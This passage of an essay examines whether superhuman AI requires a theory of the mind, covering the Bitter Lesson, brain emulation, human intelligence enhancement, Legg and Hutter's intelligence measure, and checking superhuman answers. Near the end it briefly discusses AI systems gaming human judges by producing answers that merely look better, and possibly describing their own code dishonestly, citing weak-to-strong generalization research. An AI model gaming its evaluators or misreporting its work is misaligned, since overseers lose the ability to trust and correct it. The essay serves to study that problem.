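Sutton, who had taken a learning rule from animal psychology, also wrote the best-known case against building AI on theories of human thought. In *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay, he argues that seventy years of AI research follow a pattern. Researchers build their own understanding of a subject into a program, which satisfies them and helps for a while, but then progress stalls. The breakthrough comes from people who use two general methods, search and learning, with far more computing power.

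Sutton's examples include chess, where Deep Blue's huge searches beat programs designed around human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, engineers replaced hand-made descriptions of edges and shapes with networks that learn their own. He concludes that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, and that designers should build in only the methods that let a machine discover such things for itself.

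The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected within days that people had designed the convolutional network's layout, and that it works well because they built in the fact that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture. This correction is fair, but it doesn't support Allen and Greaves's view, because engineers can borrow a layout or a learning rule from the brain without knowing how people think. Sutton's argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants a theory of cognition first, but much less of one for Hassabis, who is mostly looking for better learning methods.

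The record since 2011 supports Sutton. Allen and Greaves's example of what AI couldn't do was to infer that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. A commenter under *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, an online discussion of their article, guessed that once a machine could do this, human-level AI would probably not be far off. Ordinary chatbots now make such inferences routinely, and nobody had to discover how people make them. This refutes the claim that software with broad common knowledge and an ability to reason has to wait for a deep science of cognition. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025) argues that intelligence nevertheless has principles people could eventually learn, since the brains that first made hand-axes could also invent nuclear reactors. It adds that people will need such a science to build a superintelligence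 safely. That is a reason to want the understanding first, but it doesn't show that building a superintelligence requires it.

However, *The Bitter Lesson* doesn't imply that language models will lead to an intelligence greater than our own. Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that he considered them a dead end because they imitate what people have written and don't learn from the results of their own actions.

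### Learning from far less

The best argument left for studying the brain is that people learn from much less data than machines do. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the early teens. Alibaba trained Qwen3, a family of language models released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 27 trillion words, or about 270,000 times what the child hears. The brain also uses much less energy. Zador and colleagues report that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took over 1,000 megawatt-hours, while a human brain runs on about 20 watts. At that rate, a brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years, so training GPT-3 took nearly 300 times as much.

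Comparing them by word count is somewhat unfair to the machine. Qwen3 learned over a hundred languages and a great deal of science and programming, which no child does. Children also learn by looking, touching and asking, which the word count leaves out. A trained model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions, much as an adult can.

A child also starts with what evolution has provided, but this can't explain the whole gap. The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four possible letters, which comes to 750 million bytes uncompressed. The largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters and, at two bytes each, takes up about 600 times as much space. Whatever evolution gave children must be far more compact than a trained language model, and a better way of learning is a likely candidate. Kurzweil's point about the genome is more useful here than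 it was against the complexity brake, because it suggests there is something fairly small to find.

Researchers have tried to narrow the gap. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest begun in 2023, limits entrants to at most 100 million words of training text. The first winning model, which used a modified network design, outscored models trained on trillions of words on the contest's language tests. But those tests covered grammar and simple comprehension, not general knowledge, and entrants could train on the same text hundreds of times. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and his colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera worn on one small child's head, together with what people said to the child. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture 62 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. This shows that a general learning method can learn some word meanings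 from one child's experience, though the network falls far short of a talking two-year-old.

In video games, machines now learn roughly as fast as people. DeepMind's 2015 program needed about 38 days' worth of play to learn each Atari game, while the human testers had practised each one for about two hours. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero also had two hours per game, and its median score across 26 games was slightly higher than the testers'. It learned a model of each game and used it to plan ahead. Hassabis and colleagues had proposed this kind of planning, which people and even rats do, as a way for machines to learn from less experience. They also thought that AI had not yet captured what makes human planning so powerful.

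People might still surpass the brain without explaining it, because a designer with enough data and electricity can tolerate a wasteful learning method. The gap in efficiency between people and machines matters most where data is scarce, as in a new science where each experiment takes months. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person might have a large advantage there. It is therefore still reasonable to claim that the brain contains ideas worth borrowing, but engineers might instead find an efficient learning method by trial and error, as they found much of what they use now.

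### Copying a brain

Allen and Greaves's second route, duplicating a brain, differs because a copy might work without anyone understanding it. Cannon (2011) makes this reply in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*. If a scan recorded a brain in enough detail and a computer ran the result, the copy would think, but its makers would understand its thinking no better than their own. Running the copy a thousand times faster would then produce what Bostrom counts as one kind of superintelligence.

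Allen and Greaves had already argued that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy wouldn't be enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how the parts work together. Cannon expects that scanners will eventually record activity as well as structure. The evidence from small animals mostly supports Allen and Greaves. Biologists published the wiring of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, in 1986. In 2023 Francesco Randi and his colleagues stimulated its neurons one at a time and found that signals often spread differently than one would expect from the wiring diagram, partly because neurons also affect one another through chemicals released outside the mapped connections.

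Brain mapping has advanced far enough that in 2024 a consortium called FlyWire published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and his colleagues turned the map into a simulation in which every neuron follows the same simple rule. When they switched on the simulated fly's sugar-sensing neurons, the simulation correctly predicted many of the neurons that real flies use to begin feeding. That is an impressive result from wiring and one crude rule, but the simulation predicted only parts of a few reflexes and did not reproduce a whole fly.

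In 2025 another consortium, MICrONS, published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million connections. Tolias and his colleagues used the same project's recordings to train an artificial network to predict how the mouse's neurons would respond to films. The network could also predict their responses to kinds of image it hadn't seen. Training a network this way copies the behaviour of some brain tissue without requiring a full map or a theory.

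A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as the fly's. When researchers imaged a cubic millimetre of human cortex in 2024, the pictures filled 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes), and a whole brain is more than a million times as large. Nobody has come close to copying a whole human brain. Engineers no longer need such a copy to get capable software, so this route now matters less to the question, though AI progress has not refuted Allen and Greaves's doubts about it.

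Even a perfect copy of the brain might not help people understand it. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed why in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a 1975 chip that ran early home computers and games consoles. They used a simulation of all 3,510 of its transistors, so they could record everything that happened in it, which no one can do with a brain. They used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as examples of behaviour.

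Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording disabled the transistors in a simulated microprocessor one by one, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage. Disabling certain transistors stopped only one of three video games from starting. A researcher could mistake one of these for a transistor specific to Donkey Kong, but each only helps with simple operations that any program may use. Other transistors switched on and off in step with the brightness of the picture, although they had no special role in producing it. The methods found many real patterns, but none that showed how the chip processes information. The result suggests that better maps and recordings won't produce a theory of the brain by themselves. It doesn't show that neuroscience must fail, because neuroscientists have other methods and a chip is much less like a human brain than a mouse's brain is.

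Enthusiasts had made the simulation by photographing the chip under a microscope and tracing its wires, and it ran the games whether or not anyone could explain how. They could do this because they knew exactly what a single transistor does. Neuroscientists don't yet know as much about a single neuron, so anyone who wants to copy a brain without understanding the mind will still have to understand the brain's cells.

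## The view that smarter humans are the likelier route

A perfect copy of a brain would only be as intelligent as the person it came from, unless it ran faster. Some writers would rather start with living people, whose brains already work, and make them more intelligent by genetic, medical, educational or electronic means. Supporters of this approach, called human enhancement, often claim together that it is more likely than AI to produce an intelligence greater than ours, that it would do so sooner, and that it would be safer. Each claim could be true without the others, since a method could be certain to work but slow, or quick but dangerous.

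### Starting from a brain that works

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made an early case for building on human intelligence. He expected technology to produce superhuman intelligence within about thirty years. He thought that intelligence amplification, by which he meant improving computer networks and the links between people and computers, was probably "a much easier road" than AI alone. He reasoned that the hardest problems are already solved in humans, so building on what people have ought to be easier than working out what they are and then building machines that replicate all of it.

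Most of Vinge's proposals pair people with computers. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and machines, and he thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. But it isn't obvious that such a team counts as a smarter human, and two commenters on *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, disagree about this. One thinks the intelligence of a team of people with ever better AI has no upper limit, and the other replies that most of the intelligence would then come from the AI. If the computer keeps improving and the person doesn't, amplification gradually turns into the AI route.

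Genetic enhancement suits Vinge's reasoning better. People differ in cognitive ability partly because of their genes. The physicist Stephen Hsu writes in Nautilus' *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them* that thousands of places in the genome influence cognitive ability, each slightly. Researchers can compare the genomes and test scores of many people to estimate which variants go with higher scores. Parents using IVF could then use these estimates to choose among their embryos, and editing might one day change the variants directly.

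Suppose each of ten variants adds one point to a test score, and a couple's embryos carry between three and seven of them, averaging five. Choosing the embryo with seven gains two points over the average, even if nobody knows what the variants do in the brain. The real statistics are much messier, because a variant can be correlated with high scores without causing them.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (TsviBT) spent about a decade on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the aims its makers intend, before he turned to human enhancement. In a 2026 *FAQ*, he argues that the billions of people already alive provide most of the data needed to increase intelligence through genetic changes. He thinks these data, though incomplete, are enough to make it likely that a future child would have a world-class intellect. No such data exist for drugs or implants that might make adults smarter, and each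 person who tried one would provide a single result after a year. A growing brain can also adjust to a genetic change in ways that an adult brain can't adjust to an implant.

This is a form of selection in Ashby's sense, and it improves intelligence without requiring an understanding of the mind. The people choosing need a test and a range of candidates, and the child's mind then forms through its own development. Similarly, many parents have, by luck, had children far more capable than themselves without knowing how a brain works.

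People could therefore produce an intelligence greater than their own without a theory of the mind, but enhancement has less of an advantage over AI than Vinge supposed. He assumed that AI researchers would first have to figure out what people are. If embryo selection can work without that knowledge, its absence among AI designers is no objection to machine learning. Enhancement's remaining advantage is that geneticists start with a general intelligence, which AI researchers have to produce.

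That head start may not lead very far. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine far more intelligent than any human could design still better machines. A reader of *SRG 4* rewrites his argument with an "ultraintelligent person" who improves people, and asks whether it still works. One answer is that an ultraintelligent wasp could surpass every other wasp at everything wasps do and still be unable to build a simple computer, let alone a greater intelligence. Like Kelly's point about the frog, this doesn't show whether humans have the same limit.

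Another reader points out that a person far more intelligent than von Neumann could probably master any single field better than anyone alive, but would not have time to master them all. Such a person would be more intelligent than any human so far, but not a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. A large community of such people might come closer.

Bostrom is sympathetic to enhancement but doesn't think it is the likelier route to the highest levels of intelligence. In his 2009 essay, he called human brain power arguably the main limit on the growth of civilisation, and suggested that the wisest thing humanity could do might be to make itself smarter and wiser. But he expected machines to overtake biological brains eventually. An artificial neuron can work a million times faster than a living one. Engineers can also copy a machine, and each copy starts with everything its predecessors learned,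 whereas enhanced children would still need to be taught.

### Which would come first

Bostrom sees enhancement mainly as a step towards machine superintelligence. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), he compares several routes. Engineers might borrow the brain's basic principles, work from mathematics, search with enormous computing power, or copy a brain in detail. He prefers mathematics to borrowing or brute search because it would force the programmers to understand what they were building. But he writes that "perhaps the most attractive path" would be to improve human biology and institutions first and let more competent people build the machines. He says this would not help people keep up, because smarter humans would make faster progress in computer science and machines would overtake them earlier.

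He also thinks AI will probably arrive before copied brains, even if brain copying advances quickly, because engineers could build brain-inspired AI from partial copies, according to a quotation from his book in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a set of reader's notes. *AI versus human intelligence enhancement* (2009), a blog post, argues that a computer needs far more computing power than a brain to simulate it faithfully, because it has to reproduce every accident of biology that affects the brain's thinking. Anyone who hopes to copy people and then upgrade them before anybody builds an AI is therefore hoping that AI researchers will make little use of computers more powerful than a brain.

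Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a different difficulty with electronic links to living brains in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Screens already put information into the brain very efficiently through the eyes. An implant that did better would have to connect new knowledge to a person's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists are far from knowing how brains store either. According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom's book makes the related point that each brain represents concepts in its own way, so there is no standard format for downloading knowledge from one to another. He also thinks faster input might achieve little because the brain has other bottlenecks.

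Yudkowsky and Soares strongly favour enhancement but answer the question in their title with an unqualified no. They compare enhanced humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908 to compete with the Model T. Engineers could in principle build a horse that keeps up with a racing car, but not before they built racing cars or at about the same time. Ashby had similarly remarked that the Romans were misdirected in breeding stronger slaves to get more power.

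Hsu expected a closer race, in which each side helps the other. He uses machine learning to find genetic patterns, and he thought better methods would lead to smarter people, who would invent still better methods. He compared AI researchers to islanders who find aircraft wreckage and imagine they could soon make aluminium propellers. He wrote that a researcher might stumble on a design beyond her understanding, but that it was "hard to imagine systematic improvements without deeper comprehension". His feedback loop may yet happen, but engineers have since improved neural networks year after year without waiting for smarter people, and while understanding little of what goes on inside the networks.

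Even Benson-Tilsen concedes that genetic enhancement would be almost useless against the dangers of AI if AGI came within fifteen years, because the children would still be growing up. He thinks AGI may take longer, arguing that today's systems mostly copy skills people have already demonstrated. But these systems have recently proved conjectures that no human had managed to prove, which is hard to reconcile with his argument. He wants people to work on enhancement even if AGI would probably come first, because he thinks it would make the world safer.

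### Whether enhanced people would be safer

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares base their safety argument on human motives. They write that humans come "pre-aligned", since even the smartest have much the same social feelings as everyone else. They want researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann, who could work out how to align a superintelligence without becoming superintelligent themselves. They think today's AI researchers are no better at telling a real solution from an attractive mistake than the alchemists who sincerely believed they were close to turning lead into gold. More intelligent people might notice when they were fooling themselves. The work could still take decades, so Yudkowsky and Soares insist that governments would first have to stop the race to build superintelligence.

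The argument about motives is most convincing for small changes. A slightly smarter person has the same kind of brain and emotions as other people, and human societies have long experience of living with geniuses. Nobody has experience of minds far outside the human range. But ordinary human motives include ambition and rivalry. Vinge had hoped to find that amplification was safer, but he ended up unsure. One of his reviewers warned that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that people have evolved over millions of years to be competitive, and that a mind built from scratch might turn out more benign.

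Yudkowsky and Soares agree that it is reasonable to fear a power grab. They would guard against it by starting with visibly altruistic people, raising their intelligence slowly and placing them in well-designed institutions. Those conditions make sense for adult volunteers, but nobody can tell whether an embryo will be altruistic. Benson-Tilsen also thinks that restricting enhancement to people of good character is largely unworkable and ethically fraught. If the method is genetic and open to everyone, as he wants, society has to accept whatever the people who use it and their children decide to do.

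Benson-Tilsen argues in his 2025 essay *HIA and X-risk part 1* that making humans smarter would probably reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. He first applies what Bostrom calls the reversal test. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the risk, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level were exactly the best one, so more intelligence would probably help. He also argues that good outcomes take more ideas to produce than bad ones. For example, anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but surgery also requires knowing where to cut and what to do next. Finally, he argues that there would be less reason to gamble on AGI if millions of brilliant people were already curing diseases.

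He collects the opposing arguments in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, though he doesn't believe all of them. One reply to the reversal test is that the present level of intelligence could be special because laws and customs have adapted to it, and a rapid change might break them. Another argument is that extra intelligence might help the dangerous work more than the protective work. New ideas advance AI research quickly, whereas regulation depends more on patient persuasion, which intelligence speeds up less. AI researchers can also run many experiments at once and see what works, while alignment researchers can't safely test their ideas on the systems that worry them most.

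In the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen calculates how the benefit of enhancing people sooner depends on the yearly risk from AGI. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that somebody builds an AGI that kills everyone, and enhanced people would end the danger in year 40 instead of year 50, the benefit is the chance that the disaster would have come between those years, 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent. At a yearly risk of 10 per cent, the benefit is about 1 per cent.

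These figures assume that the enhanced people succeed and don't add to the danger in the meantime. If their research doubled the yearly risk from 5 to 10 per cent for the ten years before they succeeded, the chance of surviving to year 40 would be about 7.5 per cent, no better than the chance of surviving 50 years at the original risk.

Greater intelligence may also do little to improve judgement. A reader of Benson-Tilsen's list points out that millions of people already have very high IQs, but almost none of them work on the risks of AI. Benson-Tilsen himself gives the example of a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. Bostrom accepts that enhancement would make machine superintelligence arrive sooner, but still thinks it worthwhile to have more competent people in charge when it does. That is a reasonable bet if enhanced people would be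 wiser as well as cleverer, but the genetic evidence is mostly about test scores.

### The people who would be enhanced

Some objections to genetic enhancement would apply even if it worked. In *Experts debate*, a collection of views on editing human genes, the geneticist Francis Collins objects that future generations can't give consent. But no child consents to its genes, and parents make many irreversible choices for their children. The lack of consent doesn't by itself rule out enhancement, but it obliges parents and doctors to act in the child's interests.

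Those interests differ between selecting embryos and editing them. A child born from a selected embryo would not otherwise have existed, so it is hard to say the choice made that child worse off. Editing changes an embryo that could have grown up without the edit, and a mistake could harm the child and its descendants. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The Social and Political Dangers of Human Germline Interventions* warns of irreversible damage to health, and reports that more than 40 countries prohibit changes to the genes of embryos, eggs or sperm.

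A further worry is that children would be used to solve other people's problems. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen says the aim is to "create humans who can navigate the creation of AGI". A child could grow up knowing that its parents, or a whole movement, had chosen its genes for that job. Benson-Tilsen wants parents to make the choice for their own children, and hopes that some of those children will take up the work. But the dangers he lists include parents pressing their children into their own causes and governments forcing people to use the technology.

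The Center for Genetics and Society also fears a new eugenics and worse inequality. Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children or what they inherit, and governments once used it to justify forced sterilisation. In the debate under *New cause area* (2026), another of Benson-Tilsen's posts, one critic says that inventors don't get to decide how society uses their technology. The critic argues from history that if Bulgarians adopted genetic enhancement and Romanians banned it, Bulgarians would probably come to treat Romanians as inferiors. Benson-Tilsen replies that enhanced children would vary too much to form a distinct class, and that the technology should be cheap, legal and open to everyone. Wide access would reduce the danger of a small elite, but it wouldn't help people whose governments had banned the technology.

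Enhancing adults would avoid the problem of consent, since they could decide for themselves and, at least with drugs, stop if they changed their minds. But Benson-Tilsen doesn't know of any method for adults that he has strong reason to think would work in the near future.

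## Whether people can define and recognise a greater intelligence

Any method of selecting for intelligence needs a way to tell which candidates are better. Parents choosing among embryos would rely on test scores, but IQ scores are a poor guide for machines. Testers set the average at 100, so an IQ only compares a person with other people, and a machine might do vastly better than anyone in the comparison group. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) instead proposed an absolute measure meant to cover people, animals and machines.

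### A definition that leaves out the mind

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both AI researchers, define intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment could be a maze, a card game or a job. The agent chooses an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the two go on taking turns. The agent's intelligence, written Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is

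Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses its next action on the basis of what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. The sign Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer program could describe and that never pays a total reward of more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
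- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to the environment. It halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count for the most.

The weights are based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same first four terms, but its fifth is 58. Both rules fit, but 10 is the correct answer on an intelligence test because its rule is simpler. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight so that agents that reason this way do well on average.

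Suppose there are only two environments. One is a game that rewards the agent for switching between "up" and "down", with a complexity of 3 bits, and the other is chess, with a complexity of 10 bits. (Realistic figures would be much higher.) The switching game has a weight of 2⁻³, or 1/8, and chess 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1,024. Deep Blue earns 1 at chess and nothing at the switching game, so its score is about 0.001. A very simple learning program that remembers its last two moves earns 0.9 at the switching game and nothing at chess. It scores 0.9/8, or about 0.11, more than a hundred times Deep Blue's score.

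Legg and Hutter accept results like this one because they think Deep Blue is too inflexible to count as intelligent. But the result depends on the weights, and if the two games counted equally, Deep Blue would win by 1 to 0.9. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls the measure a conscientious effort but rejects using Occam's razor to justify it. A person can accept that simple explanations are more likely to be true and still doubt that simple tasks matter more than complicated ones.

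Legg and Hutter also admit that changing the programming language used to measure K(μ) can change which of two agents ranks higher, though they expect this to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. They suspect that people might not score very well, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses. A machine could therefore score higher than people on Υ without being able to hold a conversation.

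The measure has a highest possible score, and Hutter had already defined an agent that achieves it, called AIXI. It chooses each action as follows:

1. It considers every environment that a program could describe, and works out how well each one fits everything that has happened so far.
2. It gives the simpler environments more weight, using 2^(−K(μ)).
3. It works through every possible course of future actions and responses, and calculates the reward it can expect from each.
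4. It takes the action that leads to the greatest expected total reward.

This description contains nothing about neurons, language, emotions or how people reason. So even people who don't understand their own minds at all can define an agent that no human could beat on this measure.

Nobody can build AIXI, however, because no program can calculate K(μ) in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that describes something, one would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of those run forever, and Turing proved that no general method can identify them. Even if somebody supplied the values of K(μ), the third step would be hopeless, because with ten possible actions and ten possible responses on each turn, the next twenty turns could go in 10⁴⁰ different ways.

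### Why powerful predictors can't be simple

AIXI takes a few lines to define, and one might hope for a program that is almost as general, almost as elegant and possible to run. Legg had ruled this out for one important ability, prediction, in 2006. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, he considers programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. A predictor has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. He gives it unlimited time and data, and his argument goes like this:

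1. Take any predictor, and write a program that runs it and always prints the opposite of whatever it predicts.
2. The predictor gets every digit of the resulting sequence wrong.
3. The new program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor is.
4. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must therefore be about that complex itself.

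A predictor that always expects the last digit to repeat will fail on the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. A cleverer predictor will handle that sequence but fail on another. Legg shows that predictors exist for sequences of every level of complexity, but the predictors become more complicated as that level rises.

He also proved that no one can use mathematics to identify the most powerful ones. Suppose someone writes a program to find a predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits. The program goes through all the proofs in some formal system until it finds one showing that a particular predictor can do this, then prints that predictor. The program needs to contain only the system's rules and the number one million, so it might be about a thousand bits long. Anything it prints therefore has a complexity of not much more than a thousand bits. But a predictor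 that powerful must have a complexity of about a million bits. So the search never succeeds, and if the formal system is consistent, it contains no such proof. Legg estimates that this limit begins at a complexity of around 1,000 bits.

Legg concluded that building very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. Ashby's designer already works by experiment. A designer who insisted on proof would face both Legg's limit and the obstacle that Löb's theorem creates for proving a successor trustworthy.

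Legg's theorem gives little support to the claim that a maker cannot surpass itself. A program that takes no input can't print anything much more complex than itself, so by the theorem it can't design a predictor that covers sequences much more complex than itself. But Legg also proves that one short predictor can learn any sequence whose digits a computer can produce within a certain time limit, which doubles with each digit. Only sequences that take longer than that demand a complex predictor, and he calls them "practically impossible to compute", so a successor that couldn't predict them would hardly be worse off in practice. The short predictor takes far too long to run to be useful, so the practical difficulty is to predict well in a reasonable time.

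### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Υ puts every agent on one scale, but some writers think a single scale makes no sense. Kelly (2017) rejects a ladder of intelligence with mice near the bottom, geniuses higher up and future machines above them. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. Nobody has evidence for any such order, because animals think in different ways and are good at different things. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He expects machines to exceed people in many respects, but he doesn't expect any single machine to do everything better.

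The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2015) argues in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* that any program that makes its owner intelligent about one thing makes it stupid about others. Because brains are tiny compared with the world, evolution had to find shortcuts that work well in one area by ignoring nearly everything else. He thinks that no master algorithm for general intelligence exists, and that a mind becomes more intelligent by adding specialised programs, which he calls idiot savants, and learning when to rely on each.

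Legg's theorem gives part of Tooby's law a precise form, since every predictor fails to predict some sequence. But one agent can still be better than another at nearly everything. Most adults are better than most three-year-olds at arithmetic, cooking, chess, driving and negotiation, which is clear without a single scale of ability. If one agent does at least as well as another in every environment, and better in some, it ranks higher no matter how the environments are weighted. The weights matter only when each agent does better than the other in some environments, as Deep Blue and the simple learning program did.

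Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires only that a system greatly exceed people in virtually all domains of interest, so it doesn't need a single scale of intelligence either. Tooby's own account is compatible with such a system. He writes that as a mind combines more specialised programs, its region of competence expands and its region of foolishness shrinks but never disappears. An engineer could keep adding programs to a machine well beyond the number a human brain can hold.

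Kelly also argues from engineering trade-offs. A general-purpose tool can't outperform specialised tools at their own jobs, he says, so a general-purpose mind can't do everything as well as specialised minds do. That may be true, but an intelligence greater than ours only has to outperform people. A machine could lose to the best chess program at chess and to the best translation program at translation and still beat every human at both.

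Kelly's better argument rests on what machines have done so far. Two hundred years after the industrial revolution, he notes, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task. AI is also uneven. Models that outdo nearly everyone at many kinds of abstract work still do far worse than people on the visual test in *Import AI*. He is right that people should ask what a machine is better at. But if the answer ever becomes "almost everything", it will be hard to argue that "smarter" has no meaning.

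### Foreseeing the win but not the moves

As a young science-fiction writer, Vinge proposed a story about a human with superhuman intelligence. He recalled that the editor John Campbell told him he couldn't write it and neither could anyone else. A writer can say that a character has had a brilliant idea, but can't show the idea without thinking of it first.

Yudkowsky distinguishes this difficulty from the easier task of predicting the result. The comparison of Deep Blue with RandomBlue illustrated that someone who can't guess a strong player's next move may still be confident that it will win. Chess ratings quantify this confidence. In the usual system, a player rated D points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) points per game, counting a draw as half a point. For a lead of 400 points, this is about 0.91. Calculating ratings from past results and using them to predict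 future ones doesn't require understanding a grandmaster's moves.

This works because the official knows the aim of both players and can draw on many earlier games. Someone who didn't know the aim of chess could watch Deep Blue for a week and have no idea what position it was heading for. Designers have a similar problem if they aren't sure what goal their successor has acquired in training.

The official also knows the rules of chess, whereas nobody knows all the rules of the physical world. Yudkowsky gives the example of sending the plans for an air conditioner to people in the Middle Ages. A good craftsman might build it but wouldn't expect cold air to come out, because nobody then knew that a gas can cool when it expands. A more intelligent agent might similarly achieve a result by a method that people wouldn't recognise as one even after reading the instructions.

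David Wolpert, a physicist who also works on the theory of computation, asks what people can find out about things they can't conceive of (Wolpert 2022). A paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, can't conceive of a question, and people might be similarly limited compared with some greater mind. Wolpert thinks that human language is much more limited than people suppose. Because people express their mathematics in language, he suspects that it may be deeply limited too. He suggests that one way to learn about the inconceivable is to ask our successors, including AI.

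The philosophical article *The end of science?* is more hopeful. It distinguishes what people can represent from what they can imagine, and what the brain can do alone from what it can do with aids such as writing and instruments. Its main example is quantum mechanics. Physicists can't satisfactorily picture a particle with no definite position, but they can write equations for one and calculate the results of experiments very accurately. People might therefore reason successfully about a greater intelligence they couldn't imagine.

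Wolpert's worry does affect testing, because tests contain only questions that someone has thought of and so would miss any ability that people can't conceive of. But people could still recognise a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which only has to surpass them in the domains that interest people, as long as they can judge results in those domains. Judging results is much easier in some domains than in others.

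### Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

Mathematics provides the clearest cases of people recognising an answer they couldn't find. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps made of polynomials. For example, the map that takes (x, y) to (x + y², y) has an inverse that takes (u, v) to (u − v², v), which is also made of polynomials. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches the space around each point, and for this map it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that any polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere.

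By July 2026, work with Anthropic's AI model Fable had produced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had stood for more than eighty years. A good student could check it in an afternoon by working out the determinant with ordinary algebra to see that it is constant, then confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place, which no map with an inverse can do. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

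Most proofs are much longer than that, but people can leave the checking to a program such as Lean. A person or an AI system writes the proof in Lean's formal language, and Lean accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. Nobody has to understand why the proof works or how its author came up with it. People still need to read the statement of the theorem, because Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its readers think it means. But the statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so reading it is much less work.

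A test like this makes selection very powerful because it never accepts a wrong answer, no matter how many it checks. It also answers part of the old objection that people could never recognise the successes of a mind greater than their own. They can recognise them whenever checking an answer takes much less ability than finding it.

In other fields, answers can be checked, but only slowly. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the idea that intelligence alone could cure cancer or ageing. Researchers also have to do experiments, and living cells grow at the same rate however intelligent the researcher is. A trial of a treatment meant to add ten years to people's lives may need decades to show whether it does. That is too slow for engineers who want to compare thousands of candidates, though evolution had enough time for such slow results.

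Nobody has a reliable way to check some kinds of work. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) imagine an AI system that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Tests can show whether the program does certain things correctly, but they can't easily show whether it follows the user's intentions in every case, is safe to run, or is being described honestly by the system when users ask about it.

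Companies train chatbots largely on human judgement. People compare two of a model's answers and choose the one they think is better. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. If people can't tell which answer is better, the process will favour answers that merely look better. The test for Wiener's war machine had the same kind of fault, because the machine won on points while destroying the country.

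### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns and his colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, looked for a way to study this problem before any machine was generally more capable than people. They let a small language model play the part of the human judges and a much larger one play the part of the superhuman machine. The experiment has three stages:

1. They train the small model on a task with the correct answers, measure how well it does, and have it label a new set of examples, mistakes included.
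2. They train the large model on those labels and measure how well it does.
3. They train another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could have done. This result is the ceiling.

They then calculate how much of the gap between the weak model and the ceiling the large model has closed:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

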